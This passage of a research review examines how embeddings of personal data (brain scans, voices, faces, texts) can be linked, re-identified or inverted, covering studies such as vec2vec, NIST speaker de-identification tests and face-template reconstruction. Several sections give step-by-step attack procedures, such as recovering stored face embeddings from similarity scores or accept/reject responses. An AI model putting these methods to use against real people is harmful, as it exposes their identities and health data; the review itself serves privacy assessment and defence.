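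When Jha and colleagues removed the last goal, the share of correct matches dropped from 91% to zero. Removing the goal of returning to the starting point had the same effect.

For each pair of encoders, the vec2vec study trained its translation method on two sets of a million short texts, with no text in common. It then translated 8,192 new embeddings at a time and checked whether the closest real embedding in the other space came from the same text. It did for 82% to 100% of the texts, depending on the encoders. In some pairs, both encoders started from the same model, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly even without translation. For encoders built on different models, embeddings matched none of the time without translation and at least 82% of the time with it.

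The results were much weaker when Jha and colleagues applied the same translators, trained on general questions and encyclopaedia text, to 8,192 patient records. For encoders built on different models, between 1% and 60% of matches were correct, and for most pairs the figure was below 30%. An attacker who trained the translator on medical text might do better, but Jha and colleagues didn't test this. Translation to and from CLIP, an encoder trained on both images and text, was also unreliable, with between 0% and 72% of matches correct.

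The method also needs a large number of embeddings. For one pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues reduced the number from the unknown encoder while keeping a million from the known one:

| Embeddings from the unknown encoder | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

An attacker with only a similarity matrix could use multidimensional scaling to rebuild the embeddings up to a rotation, then apply vec2vec. The rotation probably wouldn't matter, because the translator has to learn how the two spaces are oriented anyway. But a matrix for 50,000 records contains 1.25 billion scores. A hospital or survey institute is more likely to publish one for a few thousand people, which on this evidence would be too few for vec2vec.

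### Why did comparing distances fail in the same test?

Jha and colleagues also tried Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which uses only distances. It pairs the items in two sets so that the distances within one set agree with those within the other. The researchers made the task easier by giving the method the 8,192 correct embeddings from the other encoder in shuffled order, so the two sets overlapped completely. For encoders built on different models, it still matched practically none of the texts. On average, the correct embedding ranked between 2,664th and 3,888th among the candidates, compared with about 4,096th for guessing.

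This is the closest anyone has come to testing Kroll's attack with two different text encoders, but the failure may have more to do with the search method than with the distances. In Schnaus and colleagues' test with ten classes, a version of the same method got only 34% of the pairs right, although the distances contained enough information to match them all. vec2vec also shows that the two arrangements are similar enough to match most texts, at least after training on a million examples on each side, whereas the distance method had only the 8,192 texts to work from. So an attacker with a better search, or with a few known records to start from, might succeed where Gromov-Wasserstein matching failed.

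Later work suggests that the relationship between encoders can be quite simple. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the neural networks with linear transformations, which can only rotate, stretch and shear the space. *DuoJEPA* (2026) finds that the spaces of two separately trained encoders for different kinds of data are approximately rotations of each other. An unrestricted linear map did at most slightly better than a rotation. If two spaces differed only by a rotation, an attacker could use either encoder and get the same distances as the holder. However, *DuoJEPA* used matched pairs to find the rotation, and an approximate rotation can still change the order of the nearest neighbours.

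Matched pairs make the task much easier. In *Transform Before You Query*, He, Fei and colleagues (2025) use them to protect the privacy of people searching someone else's database. The database company and the user embed the same public texts, and the user calculates a map from their own encoder's embeddings to the company's. The user can then embed a private question on their own computer, translate the embedding, and send only the result. In most tests, the number of relevant documents found fell by less than 5% compared with using the company's own encoder. The map also worked on text collections other than the one it was learned from.

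An attacker could calculate the same kind of map from leaked embeddings of known texts. With a table of distances, the attacker can use known records in a similar way. The attacker lists each unnamed record's similarities to the known records, uses their own encoder to list each named person's similarities to the same records, and compares the lists. Schnaus and colleagues mention earlier work that used a small number of matched pairs in this way to connect image and text encoders.

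### The nearest direct test

Only one study appears to have used graph matching to identify people's records from codes built with embeddings. *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* describes a replacement for Bloom filters. A small neural network first learns an embedding of 300 numbers for every possible pair of letters. The method then turns each embedding into a row of bits, picks up to 15 of the 1s in each row, and combines the rows for all the letter pairs in a name into one 1,000-bit code.

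The test used records of 251,294 North Carolina voters, with codes for first names alone, full names, and names with addresses. It also used the titles of several thousand computer science papers. The attacker used Vidanage and colleagues' graph matching method, had the same data, and knew the settings.

The new codes exposed fewer records than Bloom filters or tabulation min-hashing on every data set. They were safer than two-step hashing for short values such as names, but less safe for long ones such as titles. Their matches also became less reliable as the text grew longer. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, 99% of the matches on first and last names were real, compared with only 57% on names with full addresses. A likely reason is that every letter pair adds more 1s to the code, so codes for long texts overlap by chance.

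The attacker had large advantages because the two files overlapped completely. The encoder was also very different from those used in hospitals or face-matching services. It learned which letter pairs tend to occur near each other, not the meaning of a record, and both sides compared spellings of the same names. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether two photographs of a patient, or a medical note and a social media post from the same patient, would have similar distances to other people's photographs or texts.

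No published study appears to attach names to people's records by comparing distances between embeddings of their photographs, texts or medical histories. Schnaus and colleagues used distances alone, but they matched kinds of objects rather than individual people. Jha and colleagues matched patient records, but they had the embeddings themselves, and each record had an exact copy in the other set. A realistic test would need two different photographs or texts for each of several thousand people, with only some of the people in both files. The result would depend largely on how much closer an encoder places two records of the same person than two records of different people.

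## Do embeddings of personal records keep the person recognisable?

For several kinds of record, researchers have measured how much closer an encoder places two records of the same person than records of different people. The usual measure is rank-1 accuracy. An attacker takes an unnamed embedding, finds the closest embedding in a reference set, and guesses that both belong to the same person. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of these guesses that are right. Random guessing among 100 people would score 1%.

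### Brain scans

Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, consider a hospital that publishes embeddings of its patients' brain scans instead of the scans. The attacker has the same encoder and other scans of some of the same patients, perhaps from another clinic. For two embeddings *z* and *z′*, the attacker calculates

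score = 1 / (1 + Σ |z_k − z′_k| / (|z_k| + |z′_k|)).

The sum, called the Canberra distance, measures each difference relative to the size of the numbers, so a change from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 10 to 20. Identical embeddings have a similarity score of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the embeddings move apart. The attacker pairs each published embedding with the reference scan that has the highest score.

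Bajar and colleagues tested five freely available encoders on two research collections of scans from healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. OASIS-2 has 150 people, with scans at least a year apart. MIRIAD has 69 people, with more scans per person and as little as two weeks between them. They treated each scan in turn as the published one and used all the others in the collection as the reference set. The table gives rank-1 accuracy in per cent. For the last column, they kept only two to five scans per person, as in OASIS-2.

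| Encoder | Training material | OASIS-2 | MIRIAD | MIRIAD, fewer scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Brain scans | 92.1 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| DINO-ViT | Ordinary photographs | 82.4 | 97.5 | 96.2 |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Brain scans | 66.5 | 97.1 | 91.8 |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | Brain scans | 57.6 | 97.3 | 93.6 |
| SAM-Med3D | Medical images of many organs | 13.9 | 77.5 | 59.1 |
| Random guessing | | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

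These encoders were never trained to recognise patients, but their embeddings still keep patients recognisable, probably because the shape of a brain differs between people and changes slowly. Without any encoder, 15 anatomical measurements gave a rank-1 accuracy of 75% on OASIS-2 and 99.9% on MIRIAD. AnatCL's training uses anatomical measurements as a guide, which may explain why it is the riskiest encoder. SAM-Med3D, the least risky, learned to outline organs. But the encoders also differ in design and in how they prepare the scans, so the test can't show which difference matters.

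Bajar and colleagues use the term "re-identification" carefully, because a correct match shows only that two scans come from the same person. An attacker learns who that person is only if the reference scans are labelled with names. The researchers didn't try to name anyone. Linking two unnamed scans can still harm a patient by combining the information in both files.

The embeddings also revealed the patients' sex, and the encoders ranked quite differently on this than on how easily patients could be linked. A classifier using Brain-MRI-SSL's embeddings got the sex right 91% of the time on OASIS-2 and 95% on MIRIAD, compared with 68% and 69% for AnatCL. A hospital that chose its encoder only to make patients hard to link could therefore reveal more about them in other ways.

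The tests were easier than the attack they represent. Both scans of a person always came from the same research collection, not from two clinics with different equipment. Every scan also had a correct match in the reference set. A real attacker would often search for people who aren't in the set, and the matching rule would still return someone, who would be the wrong person.

### Does a correct nearest neighbour help with a distance table?

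These attackers had the embeddings themselves, so they could measure the distance from a named scan to an unnamed one. Kroll's attacker has only the two distance tables and needs the distance between Anna and Ben to be about the same in both.

If the embeddings of each person's records are close together, the distances between people will be similar across files. Suppose Anna's embeddings in two files are *r* apart and Ben's are *s* apart. By the triangle inequality, the distance between Anna and Ben can differ between the files by at most *r* + *s*.

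But high rank-1 accuracy doesn't guarantee that this limit is small enough to be useful. Suppose two scans of one person are always 0.5 apart, while scans of different people are between 0.9 and 1.1 apart. The nearest neighbour is then always the right person, but the limit on the change is 1.0. That is five times the range of distances between strangers, so the limit can't rule out any pair. Actual changes are usually smaller than the limit, and Niu and colleagues' theorem implies that many imprecise distances can be enough together. Still, a rank-1 result of 99% is evidence about only one condition of Kroll's attack.

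### Other medical images

Nebbia and colleagues (2025), in *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*, studied general-purpose medical encoders and reported re-identification rates of 40.3% for photographs of the retina, 46.3% for cross-section scans of the retina, and 25.9% for chest X-rays. According to Bajar and colleagues, Engelmann and colleagues replied in 2026 that near-identical images explained these results. Almost any comparison will match two pictures taken a minute apart, so such matches are weak evidence that an attacker could match pictures taken years apart. The brain-scan study is less open to this objection because it left out repeat scans from the same session.

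An encoder trained to recognise patients does far better. *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (2021) reports a test of one on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The nearest neighbour belonged to the same patient 99.6% of the time. The two X-ray results come from different tests, but the gap suggests that an X-ray contains much more identifying information than a general encoder's distances reflect. Ganz, Ammeling and colleagues (2025), in *Re-identification from histopathology images*, also re-identified patients from images of tissue samples, using fairly simple networks.

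Developers train some encoders on X-rays paired with the radiologist's written report, so that an image and its report have similar embeddings. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats this as a privacy risk, since someone with an unnamed image could search for its report. The risk extends to images and reports that the developers never used in training.

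For DNA, the evidence is less direct. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026), the attacker reconstructs genetic sequences from the embeddings, then looks for the person in a panel of candidates. An attacker who knew which parts of the genome the embeddings covered could instead embed the candidates' DNA and compare the embeddings, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Voices

Speaker-recognition encoders are trained to tell individuals apart. Some systems try to defeat them by altering a voice while keeping the words intelligible. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, tested five such systems from a programme run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025) used telephone recordings of 223 Americans and searched the originals for the speaker of each altered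 recording. The follow-up, *Beyond EER* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2026), covered four test sets of 60 to 223 speakers each, including native speakers of Spanish and Hindi. It also measured how many errors speech-recognition programs made when transcribing the altered voices.

| System | 2025: right speaker ranked first (%) | 2025: right speaker in top 50 (%) | 2026: right speaker ranked first (%) | 2026: word error rate (%) |
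|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOXLET | 12.3 | 45.1 | 23–27 | 24 |
| RASP | 3.0 | 24.9 | 8 | 44 |
| Baseline | 3.0 | 24.8 | 4–6 | not reported |
| SHADOW | 0.9 | 11.4 | 3 | 37 |
| PHORTRESS | 0.7 | 10.5 | 1–2 | 70 |
| Random guessing | 0.5 | 21.5 | not comparable | |

VOXLET keeps speech easiest to understand but is the worst at hiding the speaker. PHORTRESS reduces speaker identification to nearly random guessing, but transcription programs got most of the words in its output wrong. The identification rates in the follow-up are higher partly because its test sets are smaller, since a random guess among 60 speakers is right almost four times as often as one among 223.

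With SHADOW and PHORTRESS, the 50 closest recordings included the right speaker less often than 50 recordings picked at random would. This is probably because the closest recordings tend to include several from the same wrong speaker, so they cover fewer people. The result is therefore weak evidence that SHADOW and PHORTRESS protect people better than chance.

Kroll's attacker has only distance tables and so depends on the overall arrangement of the embeddings, which NIST also came close to measuring. The researchers found the rotation that best aligned the altered embeddings with the originals, then averaged the cosine between the two embeddings of each recording. In 2025, the average was 0.50 for the baseline, 0.49 for RASP and 0.33 for VOXLET, against 0.21 for shuffled pairs. VOXLET had therefore kept the nearest neighbours better but the overall arrangement worse. The follow-up did not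 confirm this contrast, as all three systems scored about 0.6.

A voice altered to hide the speaker's identity can still reveal other traits. In the follow-up, SHADOW's rank-1 rate was only 3%, but a classifier could tell men from women almost as well from its altered voices as from the originals.

### Faces

Many companies embed photographs with general-purpose encoders, which are not built to recognise faces. Persona, which sells identity checks, tested how well these encoders can do so anyway in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, by George, Yeh and colleagues. The company has an interest in the answer because the study also promotes its own method of removing identity from embeddings. The researchers trained a simple classifier on photographs of 320 people to judge whether two embeddings come from photographs of the same person, and tested it on 80 others. They set the classifier's threshold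 so that only about one in 10,000 pairs of strangers would pass as the same person.

With one reference photograph per person, the face-recognition models ArcFace and AdaFace linked about 94% of the pairs that showed the same person. CLIP linked 16%, the copy-detection encoder SSCD 7%, and two versions of DINO under 5%. Giving the classifier 16 photographs per person raised CLIP's figure only to 20%.

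Whether encoders such as CLIP expose very little identity, as George and colleagues conclude, depends on how many people the attacker is searching. An attacker looking for someone among 80 people could use a much looser threshold and still let few strangers through. CLIP's rank-1 accuracy in a group that small would probably be well above 16%. Among 10,000 people, however, one stranger would pass even the strict threshold on average, so most of the matches would be wrong.

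Part of CLIP's success may also come from backgrounds rather than faces. When George and colleagues included more of the background in the images, the general encoders could score two different people in the same setting as more alike than the same person in two settings. Photographs from one party may therefore have similar embeddings because they show the same room.

### Why small tests overstate the risk in large collections

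Each additional person in the reference set is another chance for a stranger to lie closer than the right person. If every stranger has the same probability *p* of doing so, and the reference set has one record for each of *N* people, then

rank-1 accuracy = (1 − p)^(N−1).

AnatCL's 92% among 150 people corresponds to a *p* of about 1 in 1,800. With that *p*, the formula predicts 57% among 1,000 people and almost 0% among 10,000.

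This is too pessimistic about the attacker's chances, because some people are much easier to recognise than others. Suppose instead that for nine scans in ten, a stranger has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being closer, and for the remaining scans a 1 in 100 chance. The accuracy among 150 people is again 92%, but it falls far more slowly:

| People in the reference set | Everyone equally recognisable | Some people much easier to recognise | Random guessing |
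|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 92% | 92% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 89% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 81% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | almost 0% | 33% | 0.001% |

A test with 150 people can't distinguish these two cases, so the brain-scan results don't show what would happen in a national archive. For the same reason, rank-1 rates from different studies can't be meaningfully compared without considering how many people each study tested.

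Attackers can also shrink the reference set. In Kroll's simulation, age band and sex left about 6% of the named people as candidates for each row, which would reduce 10,000 people to about 620. If the file doesn't state the patient's sex, the embedding may reveal it.

Bajar and colleagues therefore also calculate a measure of linkability that hardly depends on the number of people. It compares the scores of pairs of scans from the same person with those of pairs from different people, and ranges from 0 if the two sets of scores overlap completely to 1 if they don't overlap. For AnatCL it was 0.93 on OASIS-2 and 0.97 on MIRIAD, and for SAM-Med3D it was 0.26 and 0.51. A hospital with several scans per patient can calculate it before publishing anything.

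An average can still hide which people are easiest to find. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* produces a shortlist of candidates for each document, and the data holder chooses the probability that the list contains the right person. The test attacker uses a language model to extract clues from a medical summary and rank the candidates. If a shortlist has only three names, the hospital can withhold that summary or remove more details from it.

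### How well could the best attacker do?

A rank-1 test shows only how one attack performed, and a better one might exist. In *Measuring Re-identification Risk*, Carey, Dick and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at Google, calculate the highest success rate any attacker could reach. They consider services that reduce a person's history to a compact summary, such as a favourite music genre, sometimes chosen partly at random.

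Let P(i, o) be the probability that person *i* receives the output *o*. The attacker knows all these probabilities, sees the output of one of *n* people picked at random, and has to say whose it is. The best strategy is always to name the person most likely to receive that output. The success rate is then

(1/n) · Σ_o max_i P(i, o),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs.

For example, suppose a service describes Anna as "opera" or "pop", each half the time, and Ben as "jazz" or "pop", each half the time. The largest probability for each of the three outputs is ½, so the success rate is (½ + ½ + ½) / 2 = 75%. If the attacker sees one output from each person and tries to match them, the match is uncertain only when both outputs are "pop". This happens a quarter of the time, and a guess is then right half the time, so the success rate rises to 87.5%. Outputs for a whole group can therefore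 reveal more than the same outputs seen one at a time.

If everyone has the same output probabilities, the formula gives a success rate of 1/n, which is random guessing. If everyone always receives an output that nobody else has, it gives 100%. Under k-anonymity, the success rate is at most 1/k. If each person's output satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε, the success rate is at most e^ε/n.

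The formula is hard to apply to embeddings. The proofs cover only a finite list of possible outputs, and calculating the limit for photographs would require knowing the probability of every possible embedding for every person. If a company always released the same embedding for a user, that embedding would almost certainly be unique, and the limit would be 100%, which is useless.

### The test on Chrome's Topics API

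Carey and colleagues applied the framework to the Topics API, which Google designed to let advertisers learn about people's interests without tracking cookies. Each week, the browser chose a user's five most common topics from a list of about 350. A website that requested a topic received one of the five at random or, 5% of the time, a random topic from the whole list. Two websites could pool the topics they received and try to identify the visitors they shared.

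The simplest attack picks the user whose sequence of topics matches in the most weeks. A better one gives more weight to rare topics, because two users are less likely to share them by chance. Carey and colleagues tested both attacks, and a neural network trained to recognise matching sequences, on simulated outputs for 10 million users, based on real browsing histories. Even after eight weekly profiles, the best attack was right less than 3% of the time.

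An accuracy of 3% is low, but a random guess among 10 million people would be right only once in 10 million attempts. A website that matched all of them with 3% accuracy would get up to 300,000 people right, although it couldn't easily tell which ones. Carey and colleagues also tested a public data set of the songs that about a million people had listened to. Four randomly chosen songs from each of two samples were enough to match a person 1% of the time.

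Other researchers reported much higher figures for the Topics API. In *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack* (2023), an attack succeeded with probability 0.17 on data from real users. Dick, Epasto and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs*, explain that estimates differ by orders of magnitude largely because of the data. Academic studies often had only 100 to 2,000 users. Google's researchers had hundreds of millions, and they published an artificial data set with re-identification rates similar to those of the real data so that outsiders could repeat the tests at a realistic scale.

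Google's low figure could understate the risk of re-identification, because Carey and colleagues assumed that the attacker had only the topics, whereas real websites also have information such as a visitor's device and approximate location. The figure could also be too high, because they assumed that every user visited both websites every week, which would rarely happen.

### Linkability is not memorisation

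A model memorises a person's record if someone can use the model to recover details of that record or confirm that it was in the training data. Linkability also concerns records that were not in the training data. None of the five brain-scan encoders was trained on OASIS-2 or MIRIAD, so their embeddings made people in those datasets recognisable without the encoders having memorised their scans. Deleting a patient's scans from the training data would not have prevented this.

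A model can also expose a patient by memorising their data, even if it never produces a usable embedding. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) describes a scenario in which a company releases a model that generates artificial brain scans. A user asks for an ordinary scan and receives a near-copy of one from the training data, with enough distinctive anatomy to identify the patient.

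In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) looked for memorisation in EHRMamba2, a model trained on public hospital records. The model reads a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. The researchers tried to predict sensitive diagnoses, such as addiction, from the embeddings of a history's first 10 to 50 codes. Their predictions were close to chance, even when they trained the classifier on some of the model's training data. They also couldn't reliably tell 10,000 training records from records the model had not been trained on.

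The negative result for embeddings is weaker than it looks, because the classifier Tonekaboni and colleagues used may have missed information that the model could use. When they had the model continue the histories itself, it predicted the same kinds of diagnosis with a score of 0.72 to 0.75 after 50 codes, where 0.5 is chance. These predictions need not be memorised. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of an immune cell, as a doctor might. To test for memorisation, the researchers changed the patient's age slightly, since a prediction that then disappeared was probably memorised from one person. In the two cases they illustrate, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the prediction held for people of similar ages.

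Knolle and colleagues measured membership inference against medical models separately for each patient. According to their university in Munich, TUM (2026), earlier assessments measured only the average risk across all patients, which made the models look safer than they were. Nature Asia (2026) reports that people with unusual data were more exposed and that attacks succeeded more often against larger models.

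Researchers have tested health-record models for memorisation much more than for linkability. Tonekaboni and colleagues did not test whether embeddings of two parts of one patient's history lie closer together than embeddings from two different patients. An attacker would need that to be true to match the two parts.

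## What do the similarity scores returned by an API reveal?

Someone who can send queries to a search service can often work out the stored embeddings from its scores. This attacker can supply known records as queries, while the reader of a published distance table needs to have some already.

### Each score is an equation

Suppose a service stores an embedding *f* of *d* numbers, scaled to length 1. The attacker sends a photograph or text whose embedding *q* the attacker knows, also of length 1. The service returns the cosine similarity, which is

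q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + q_d f_d = c.

The attacker knows every *q* and the score *c*, so this is a linear equation in the unknown numbers f₁ to f_d. After *d* queries, the attacker has *d* equations, which have exactly one solution if no query embedding is a weighted sum of the others.

If the stored embedding (f₁, f₂) is (0.6, 0.8), an attacker's first query, (1, 0), returns a score of 0.6, so f₁ = 0.6. A second query, (0.8, 0.6), returns 0.96, so 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × f₂ = 0.96 and f₂ = 0.8. The first score had already narrowed the embedding to (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8), the only vectors of length 1 that begin with 0.6.

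If the service returns distances instead, the attacker needs one more query, as in lateration from known records. If a service returns a score for every stored record, the same *d* queries recover all the records. Some services accept a list of numbers as a query instead of a photograph or text. The attacker can then send (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, and each score is one of the stored numbers.

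*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2025) tested this on face-recognition systems that store embeddings of 512 numbers. The systems used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compare embeddings without decrypting them. With 513 distance scores per person, the attack recovered the embeddings almost perfectly in 13 seconds. With 512 cosine scores, recovery was less exact because that system's encryption adds more noise, but every recovered embedding was still close enough to pass as the right person. Encrypting the stored embeddings does not prevent this attack, because the system has to return a correct score to be useful.

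### What makes the attack harder

The attacker needs the query embeddings, which usually requires having the encoder, and that is hard to get if a hospital has trained its own. But an attacker who can use the service to compare pairs of their own photographs doesn't need the encoder. Multidimensional scaling turns the scores for those pairs into positions, up to a rotation, and the attacker can then place each stored record among them.

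Rounding the scores may not protect the embedding. If an attacker sends 512 queries at right angles to one another and the service rounds each score to two decimals, each recovered number is off by about 0.003, and the recovered embedding has a cosine of about 0.998 with the true one. Rounding to one decimal hinders the attacker much more, because a typical number in such an embedding is about 0.04 and would become 0. Rounding errors also have a larger effect when the queries are similar. In the example above, rounding 0.96 to 1.0 would change f₂ from 0.8 to 0.87, whereas a query of (0, 1) would have returned 0.8 exactly. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) reports that rounding did not stop an attack that improves a face step by step.

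A service that returns scores only for the top *k* records gives an attacker fewer equations per query. Recovering 1,000 records of 512 numbers each requires 512,000 equations. At ten scores per query, that takes at least 51,200 queries, compared with 512 when each query returns every score. Recovering one chosen record can take far fewer, since the attacker can keep the queries close enough to it that it always appears in the top ten. But those queries resemble one another, which increases the effect of rounding errors.

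Limiting the number of queries slows the attack. At ten queries a day, 512 queries take about 51 days. But an attacker who knows what typical embeddings look like needs fewer. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, calculated the principal components of a large set of face embeddings and used the directions of greatest spread as queries. About 50 scores were enough to recover a 512-number embedding almost exactly, and about 60 were enough when the queries were embeddings of real faces. The same method needed more than 500 scores when the queries were random vectors. Face embeddings evidently vary very little in most of their 512 directions, so a limit of ten queries a day would protect them for about five days.

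### When the service only accepts or rejects

Some systems return no score at all. They compare the score with a threshold *T* and tell the user only whether the face matches. The attack by Rahimi and colleagues still works in this case:

1. Try embeddings of different faces until the system accepts one. If it wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000, this takes about 1,000 attempts.
2. Move away from the accepted embedding in a random direction until the system rejects the result.
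3. Try the point halfway between the accepted and rejected embeddings, and keep halving the gap. After 20 attempts, the attacker has a point almost exactly on the boundary, where the cosine with the stored embedding is *T*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 512 directions and solve the 512 equations.

The attacker doesn't need to know *T*, because a wrong value only changes the solution's length, which the attacker can scale back to 1. The same trick would work on a service with an unexplained scale, since queries with equal scores must have equal cosines.

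The attack recovered between 97.6% and 100% of the embeddings almost exactly, but needed more than 10,000 attempts per person. Adding a model that generates realistic faces reduced this to about 2,000. Few login systems would allow 2,000 attempts on one account. Rahimi and colleagues also assume that the attacker can submit embeddings directly, as someone in control of the camera or its software could, whereas an ordinary user can only show the camera a face.

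### From a recovered embedding to a person

What an attacker can learn from an embedding depends on what the collection already contains. If its records have no names, the attacker doesn't need to rebuild a photograph to identify someone. They can embed photographs of named people and look for the closest match, as in the tests with brain scans. Guo and Du (2026), in *FaceLinkGen*, attacked three recent systems that transform face images to hide them from the company doing the matching. They linked the transformed data to the right person more than 98.5% of the time without recovering the original pixels. Their attack started with the transformed data, which an attacker who had only scores would first have to recover.

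An attacker with no named candidates can try embedding inversion, which means rebuilding the record from its embedding. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues used their program, vec2text, to recover 92% of texts of 32 tokens (word pieces) exactly. It also recovered 89% of the full names in a set of clinical notes whose real names had been replaced with invented ones. If the recovered text includes the person's name, the attacker doesn't need a linkage attack.

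vec2text uses two language models. The first turns the embedding into a rough guess at the text. The second embeds the guess with the same encoder, compares the result with the target and rewrites the text to bring the two closer. It repeats this until the embedding stops improving.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text on 8.8 million web passages for newer encoders. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, this took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. They then tried to recover texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 of each kind. The table gives the percentage recovered word for word, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

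| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General prompts | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Computer code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The newest encoders are no safer here than GTR-base, an older free one. The high figure for health-related prompts comes from chatbot requests that contain words such as "doctor" or "symptom", not from patient records. Many of these requests probably follow a familiar pattern that a language model could complete from a few clues. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the program recovered names, numbers or diagnoses. Their figures are lower than Morris and colleagues' 92%, but they used different texts and allowed only five rounds of correction.

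All of these tests started from the embedding. An attacker with exact scores would have the same embedding, but one with rounded scores would have a slightly wrong one, and none of the tests shows how much that error matters for text. Keeping the encoder secret gives partial protection. Raelijohn and colleagues compared published inversion attacks and found that each needs either access to the encoder or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings, though a small set is enough for some attacks.

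### Guessing what a picture shows

An attacker can also learn what a photograph shows without rebuilding it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, attacked four image encoders, including Google's and Cohere's. They used matched pairs of embeddings to calculate a linear map from the unknown encoder's space to the space of a model they controlled. In that space, they found the descriptive tags closest to each image, such as "man riding horse", and had a language model turn the tags into a caption.

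The attack found the exact tags less than a quarter of the time, but it often found closely related ones. With 10,000 matched pairs, the captions shared almost half their wording with captions written from the correct tags. Another model then predicted the type of scene with a score of roughly 0.75 to 0.88 out of 1.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that a single matched pair is enough to leak some information, but their own formula makes this doubtful. A linear map calculated from one pair sends every embedding to a multiple of the same point, so the attack would retrieve the same tags for almost any picture. The score of about 20 out of 100 they report for one pair is therefore probably what a generic caption would get. The improvement from there to almost 50 is better evidence of a leak.

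These were everyday scenes, and nobody tried to identify the people in them. But for a hospital or an insurer, the scene itself can be sensitive. A photograph of a man in a wheelchair outside a clinic reveals something about his health to anyone who knows the photograph is of him.

### Rebuilding faces from match scores

The oldest method is hill climbing, in which the attacker submits a face, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the score rises. Biometrics researchers described this in the early 2000s. It requires no knowledge of the encoder, but it is slow. In tests by Rahimi and colleagues, hill climbing was still far from the stored embedding after 4,000 attempts, while solving the equations took 513.

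The method of Mohanty, Sarkar and Kasturi, in *Face Template Reconstruction from Match Scores*, which they published in full in 2007, avoids trial and error. It works in three steps:

1. Compare up to 600 photographs of strangers with one another through the recognition system. Use multidimensional scaling to turn the resulting distances into positions, and find a linear transformation that takes the photographs' pixels to those positions.
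2. Compare the same photographs with the target's account and use the distances to locate the target among them.
3. Run the transformation backwards to turn the target's position into a picture.

The researchers set a commercial system to accept 1% of strangers. After 600 comparisons, it accepted the rebuilt faces for 94% of the accounts in one set of 100 people and 82% in another. Rounding the scores to two significant digits made almost no difference, but rounding them to one digit reduced the success rate after 450 comparisons from about 90% to 24%.

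Modern encoders are far from linear in the pixels, so later attacks search among realistic faces instead. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) represents any face as an average face plus a weighted sum of 1,024 "eigenfaces", the principal components of a large set of photographs. The attack starts from the average face. At each step, it shifts the weights slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, submits both resulting faces, and moves towards the one that scored higher. The attack took about 40,000 queries per face.

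The researchers then tested whether a second recogniser, which the attack had never queried, would match the rebuilt face to the target. They replaced one photograph in each pair of the same person with the rebuilt face and used the recogniser to distinguish these pairs from pairs of strangers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 99% for real photographs and 50% for guessing. On harder photographs, taken at different ages or in profile, it was right 82% to 83% of the time.

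Checking the reconstructed image with a second recogniser matters because an attack can exploit one encoder's peculiarities and produce an image that doesn't resemble the person. In Razzhigaev and colleagues' tests, the score on the attacked system kept rising for 45,000 steps, but the second recogniser's score levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000 and could then fall. Rahimi and colleagues found a similar gap with faces rebuilt from recovered embeddings, which passed the attacked system more than 98% of the time. The faces passed between 25% and 80% of the time when tested with a different encoder against a different photograph of the same person, depending on the encoder and the threshold.

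*Scores Tell Everything about Bob* (Kim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of queries needed to attack live services. The attack compares every target with the same set of about 100 artificial faces, then combines the scores into a new face. The artificial faces have embeddings that point in very different directions, so each score adds new information. The attack needs no knowledge of the encoder. It fooled the open-source recogniser CosFace more than 96% of the time and AWS's CompareFaces service more than 20% of the time. Part of the difference may be because AWS doesn't explain its score scale. A follow-up, *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, reports a success rate over 93% against CompareFaces, but it aims to generate faces that the service accepts as the target, and these don't have to look like the target.

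| Attack | What the system returns | Queries per face | Needs the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohanty and colleagues | Score | 600 | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Score | 100 | No |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | Score | 40,000 | No |
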